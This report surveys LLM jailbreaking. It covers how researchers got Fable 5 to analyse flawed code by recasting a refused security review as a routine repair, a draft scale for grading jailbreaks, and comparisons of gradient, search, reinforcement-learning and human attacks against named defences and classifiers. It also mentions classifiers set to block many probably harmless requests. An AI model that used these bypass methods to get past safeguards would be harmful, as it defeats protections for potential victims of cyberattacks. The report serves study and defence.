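The low prices matter as much as the high ones to anyone choosing a method of attack, because they suggest there is little reason to compute an attack against a weakly defended model. The software needed no gradients, and some of the successful building blocks came from public forums. FAR.AI estimates that a person could find them there in about fifteen minutes.

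### How a plain request took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public on 9 June 2026. It shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws and which Anthropic gave only to a few trusted partners. Because the public could use Fable 5, Anthropic added classifiers and, as a safety margin, set them to block many requests that were probably harmless.

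Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic asked to read their paper, described the method in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave the model some code with known flaws and some with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to examine the code for security problems but complied when they asked for it as a routine repair. They then turned its output, in several manual steps, into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris considers this everyday defensive work, not a bypass. But a model must find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could learn from the same output.

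Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also described it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies also called officials. On 12 June the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models. That evening the Commerce Department sent a letter requiring an export licence for any use by a foreign national, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

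Anthropic objected the same night. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company called the jailbreak narrow and said the demonstration it had seen revealed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. It also said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, that perfect resistance is probably impossible for any developer, and that the government's standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if applied industry-wide.

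Officials gave a different account. One told Fox Business that Anthropic had not taken requests to fix the problem seriously enough (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). According to the same report, the workaround gave access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model, which Anthropic denies. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), another official complained that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. Anthropic replied that the government had explicitly approved the release. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Amazon said only that governments often ask it for security advice and that it doesn't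 share the details.

The evidence on the technical question favours Anthropic. Moussouris read the paper and supports Anthropic's description, though Anthropic had chosen her. The officials quoted by Axios and Fox Business offered no technical details of a wider breach. But Anthropic later acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that in one case the model had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. It added that every other model it tested could do the same, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

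The order is poor evidence of how dangerous the jailbreak was, because the government had other reasons to be wary of Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pushing for export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had learned that Anthropic had given Mythos to a South Korean telecommunications company they suspected of ties to China.

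Commerce restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations on 26 June and withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Moussouris had warned that nobody could fix the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders, and Anthropic concedes that the new classifier flags harmless coding requests more often. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credited two weeks of joint work, but Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was not clear which changes had persuaded officials.

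### Grading a jailbreak

Much of the dispute arose because there was no agreed way to rate how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks on four criteria.

| Criterion | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | It significantly speeds up even experts |
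| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many kinds of target or task |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning it into an attack takes skill and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak counts as informational. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell just before then would have rated as serious, but today it would rate zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

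By this measure the Amazon bypass would probably also rate zero, despite being easy to find and use, provided that Anthropic's comparisons with other models are right. Anthropic drafted the scale and has an obvious interest in that result, but the principle is sound, since a jailbreak that yields only what free tools already provide does little harm. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, independently proposes a similar test of what a jailbreak unlocks. It adds a criterion that Anthropic's draft lacks, which is whether the jailbreak still works beyond a single exchange, in long tasks that the model carries out by itself. That matters for Fable 5 because CNAS also reports that the UK AI Security Institute built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to such tasks within days.

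Neither scheme distinguishes between jailbreaks written by a person and those written by a program. Under Anthropic's draft, a computed suffix would score low on discoverability as long as its finder kept it private. It could score high on ease of weaponization from the start, because using it would take no more skill than copying and pasting.

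## Do optimized attacks beat jailbreaks written by people?

People clearly beat GCG in the main direct comparison, from 2024, even though GCG used the models' weights and the people saw only the models' replies. Other kinds of optimization have done better. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported an AI system that beat human testers by a wide margin without relying on its target's gradients.

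In 2023 there were good reasons to expect optimized attacks to beat jailbreaks written by people. Once somebody has written the program, running it takes no ingenuity, and a suffix that works on many requests can be reused in seconds. The suffixes also look nothing like the role-play and cover stories that people write, so training a model to refuse known human tricks may leave it exposed to optimized ones. In research on images, simple gradient algorithms had already broken defences far more effectively than any person could.

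### Four ways to find an attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes all attacks on language models as versions of one loop, in which the attacker proposes candidate texts, scores them, keeps the best and revises them. The methods differ mainly in how they produce new candidates and in what the attacker needs.

| Method | Where new candidates come from | What the attacker needs |
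|---|---|---|
| Gradients (GCG) | Slopes of the loss, which suggest replacement tokens | The target's weights, or those of another model if the attack transfers |
| Search | A language model that rewrites earlier attempts | The target's replies |
| Reinforcement learning | A language model that training rewards for successful attacks | The target's replies, and enough computing power to train the attacking model |
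| People | Imagination, experience, and trial and error | A chat window |

Nasr and colleagues ran a search in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote new versions of the attack and a second model rated each from 1 to 10. Most early attempts fail, and unlike a pass-or-fail result, a rating shows how close each one came. In their reinforcement-learning attack, the attacking model had five tries per session and received a score after each one. Training then adjusted the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

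Both attacks had more information than the minimum in the table. The search had access to the confidence scores of the detectors it was meant to fool, and the reinforcement-learning attack used the probability that the target gave to a chosen reply. Users of an ordinary chatbot can't see these scores or probabilities.

### People against six programs

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han et al., 2024) compared professional red-teamers with six automated attacks, including GCG. The targets were four versions of a small Llama-3 model, each with a different defence. Up to three people worked separately on each of 240 harmful requests, for at most 30 minutes per person. A jailbreak counted as successful only if a human reviewer and GPT-4o both judged the reply harmful.

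People succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences where reported success rates for automated attacks were in the single digits. On CYGNET, a closed model, people reached 70.4%, while its developers had reported 0% for every automated method they tried. On the three open models, Li and colleagues favoured the programs by counting a success if any of the six automated attacks worked on a request, but people still did better by 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points. People's successful jailbreaks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence.

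The comparison was uneven, however, and Li and colleagues urge caution about it. The programs had to succeed with a single message, whereas people could hold a conversation, and about 92% of the successful human jailbreaks used more than one turn. The programs also ran on default settings. The result may therefore be due as much to conversation as to the use of human attackers.

Programs can also jailbreak models through conversation. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) instructed four reasoning models to jailbreak nine other models over ten turns, with no further human help. For 68 of 70 harmful requests, at least one pairing of attacker and target produced an answer with the maximum harm score. The paper's headline success rate of 97% combines results from all the pairings, and no single pairing achieved it. Results for individual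 targets ranged from 90% for DeepSeek-V3 to 2.9% for Claude 4 Sonnet. When the researchers sent the same requests directly, no target gave a maximum-score answer more than 4.3% of the time. They didn't test GCG or human attackers, but their results suggest that much of the advantage Li and colleagues found came from conversation.

### Twelve defences and a contest

Nasr and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They tested twelve published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero, against the adaptive attacks they thought most likely to work on each.

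| Type of defence | Name | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% (search) |
| | RPO | 98% (reinforcement learning), 96% (gradients) |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% (reinforcement learning) |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% (search) |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | 90% or more (search) |
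| | PIGuard | 71% (search) |
| Hidden check that the attacker isn't meant to know | MELON | 95% (search) |
| | Data Sentinel | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's chosen task (reinforcement learning) |

The rates are not comparable from row to row, because the researchers mostly kept each defence's original test. They do show that a low success rate for attacks fixed in advance is weak evidence that a defence works. MetaSecAlign's reported rate on such a test had been 2%. Giving the attacking model a full description of MELON raised the search's success rate to 95%, from 76% when it had no information about how the defence worked.

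The researchers also ran a prompt injection contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The search succeeded in 69% of the 29 scenarios that both it and the participants attempted, using up to 800 queries for each. At least one participant succeeded in every scenario.

That collective score overstates how good individual people are at these attacks. If 400 people attempt a scenario and each has only a 1% chance, there is a 98% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98). The search had only one run per scenario, and Nasr and colleagues think repeated runs would have helped it considerably. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. A single run of the search was thus about as good as a strong individual but worse than the whole group.

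The contest also doesn't directly settle the question for jailbreaks. All 29 scenarios involved prompt injection, and only two of the twelve defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were mainly meant to stop jailbreaks. The contest didn't compare people with GCG either.

### Are gradient attacks unreliable?

Nasr and colleagues call gradient attacks "still unreliable" and generally recommend the other three methods, but their experiments hardly test this claim. They ran GCG against only one defence, RPO, where it succeeded 96% of the time, two percentage points behind reinforcement learning. RPO, which adds a protective text to the prompt, may have been easy to beat, since the researchers saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with such defences and without them. The 96% may therefore mainly reflect GCG's ability to break the underlying model.

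The conclusion is based on earlier experience with automated attacks. They were slow and expensive, they needed a lot of tuning, and expert humans routinely outperformed them.

Some of the unreliability seems to come from poor tuning, though. *Claudini* (2026) gave AI coding agents a library of more than 30 attack algorithms, most of them descended from GCG, and had them write and test improved versions. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open safety classifier from OpenAI. The best existing algorithm got it to pass 48% of 40 new requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the best agent-written one reached 80%. The older algorithm's suffix fit the single training request almost perfectly but worked less well on new ones.

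The agents' algorithms also succeeded every time against the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, compared with 82% for the best existing algorithm after tuning. In this test, the attack only had to make the model print one particular word, which is easier than making an agent carry out an action. The researchers had developed the algorithms on other models but computed the suffixes with MetaSecAlign's own weights, so the result doesn't show that a suffix computed on one model works on another.

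*Claudini* found few new ideas in the agents' work. The agents mostly combined published methods and adjusted their settings, which suggests that human researchers had not made some easy improvements. This weakens the case that gradient attacks are inherently unreliable. It doesn't show that these attacks beat jailbreaks written by people, because the paper includes no human attackers and all the algorithms require the target's weights.

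### Why text attacks resemble computer security

Nasr and colleagues argue that attacks on language models resemble attacks on ordinary computer systems more than attacks on image classifiers. People who break into computer systems use automated tools, but the important new attacks usually come from human ingenuity. Automated attacks dominate only when the problem reduces to a simple search, such as guessing passwords.

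Attacking an image classifier is close to such a problem, and no person could work out the pixel changes by hand. Text is harder for a program to attack with, because a small change in wording can shift a model's behaviour a lot and in ways that are hard to predict. It is easier for a person, who can read the model's reply and think of a better approach.

A strong gradient attack is a demanding test of an image classifier, but a persuasive paragraph may still jailbreak a chatbot that withstands GCG. Li and colleagues found that CYGNET resisted automated attacks better than one of the open defences, but their red-teamers broke CYGNET more often.

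The argument shows that breaking a chatbot takes ingenuity, but it doesn't show that a person has to supply it. Nasr and colleagues were careful to say that human attackers were more successful "at this moment in time".

### AI systems as attackers in 2026

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported the strongest counterexample to the claim that people write better jailbreaks than automated attacks do. Its fully automated black-box attack used no gradients and found universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers with 660,000 queries, for about $330, and against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 with 800,000 queries, for about $210. The attack took months to develop, and the Institute ran it on accounts exempt from bans.

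Those conditions matter more than the price. An ordinary account that triggered so many warnings would probably be shut down quickly. Even with UK AISI's help, a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce the attack. The program also didn't replace people entirely, because UK AISI used a simple jailbreak found by people to overcome the main model's own refusals. Still, Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met its bounty programme's standard for a universal jailbreak, which people had found very hard to meet.

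In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reported an even larger gap between a program and people. It describes an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning against a group of defending models that improved at the same time. On prompt injection scenarios that were not part of its training, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% and human red-teamers in 13%. The target was GPT-5.1, an older model, and the announcement doesn't specify how much time or how many attempts each side had. Such an attacker is also hard to obtain, since OpenAI used about as much computing power as in some of its largest post-training runs.

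OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. This is a large improvement, but it is weak evidence that the model would resist an attacker it wasn't trained against.

According to *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news outlet 智东西, Anthropic's Anvil system runs many copies of Claude that attack a model and revise their approach after each reply. Anthropic tested it on eight biology questions from a human bounty programme, each against three generations of classifiers. Anvil found a more serious jailbreak than the human testers in 23 of the 24 pairings of question and classifier, and tied in the other. It took one or two days to obtain significantly harmful information, whereas people often spent weeks without matching it.

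In a cybersecurity test, outside experts attempted 22 of 24 combinations of task and model and reported success in 11. Anthropic rejected nine of these successes because the experts had used a less protected model for part of the work. Anvil succeeded in all 24, each within three and a half hours.

People still contributed ideas that Anvil missed. When Anthropic had Claude sort samples of human and Anvil attacks into 54 strategies, 30 appeared in both sets, 18 only in the human attacks and 6 only in Anvil's. But Anvil usually carried out the shared strategies better, with a higher average score on 21 of the 30. This suggests that its advantage lies more in persistence and execution than in originality. Researchers can also give Anvil strategies to start from, so some of its ideas may have come from people.

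The results come from Anthropic, which built the system, and an outsider could not easily repeat them. The attacking model's own safeguards blocked up to 97% of sessions when Anthropic left them on. A criminal would need a similarly capable model without those safeguards.

Neither company reports a comparison with GCG. The nearest evidence is the June 2026 prompt injection test, in which TAP, with GPT-5 writing its attacks, succeeded almost twice as often as GCG. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) found that attacks that adapt over repeated attempts accounted for most of the remaining successes against those two models, while fixed ways of disguising a request almost never worked. Programs that adapt to the target's responses now have the advantage, whether or not they use gradients.

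### What do real attackers use?

The attackers in all of these tests had permission. A criminal may care less about achieving the highest success rate than about cost, effort and the risk of losing an account, which favours methods that already work. A criminal doesn't need a gradient search if a prompt from a public forum works, or if an ordinary request to fix code gets past the safeguards, as it did with Fable 5.

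Some attacks succeed outside the laboratory, but data from real traffic don't always show how. 智东西 reports that Anthropic measured how often real requests extracted its models' hidden reasoning. For Claude Opus 5 the rate fell from 18.6% to 8.1% as Anthropic improved its defences, and for Fable 5.1 it fell from 33.8% to zero. These figures don't separate attacks written by people from attacks written by programs.

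Developers would have trouble settling this question through their own investigations. A company sees the message but not the search that produced it. If the suffix works and no classifier flags the exchange, the company may have no reason to investigate. Even if a message looks suspicious, the company may not be able to tell whether the sender computed the suffix or copied it from someone else.

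Companies might notice widespread use of GCG's typical output, because a string of unrelated tokens is extremely improbable as language. Hagendorff and colleagues note that a filter that measures this improbability can easily detect such strings. A criminal who wanted to avoid attention would do better with readable text.

Attackers can also avoid the company by using an open model. Anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing, and then ask it for anything without a suffix. GCG is easiest to run on open models, where people seeking forbidden answers need it least.

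The exception is an open-weight model that someone else is running. If a company builds an email assistant on one, an attacker can download the same weights and compute gradients, but can't retrain the company's copy. A suffix hidden in an email could then be useful, and it wouldn't have to transfer to an unfamiliar model.
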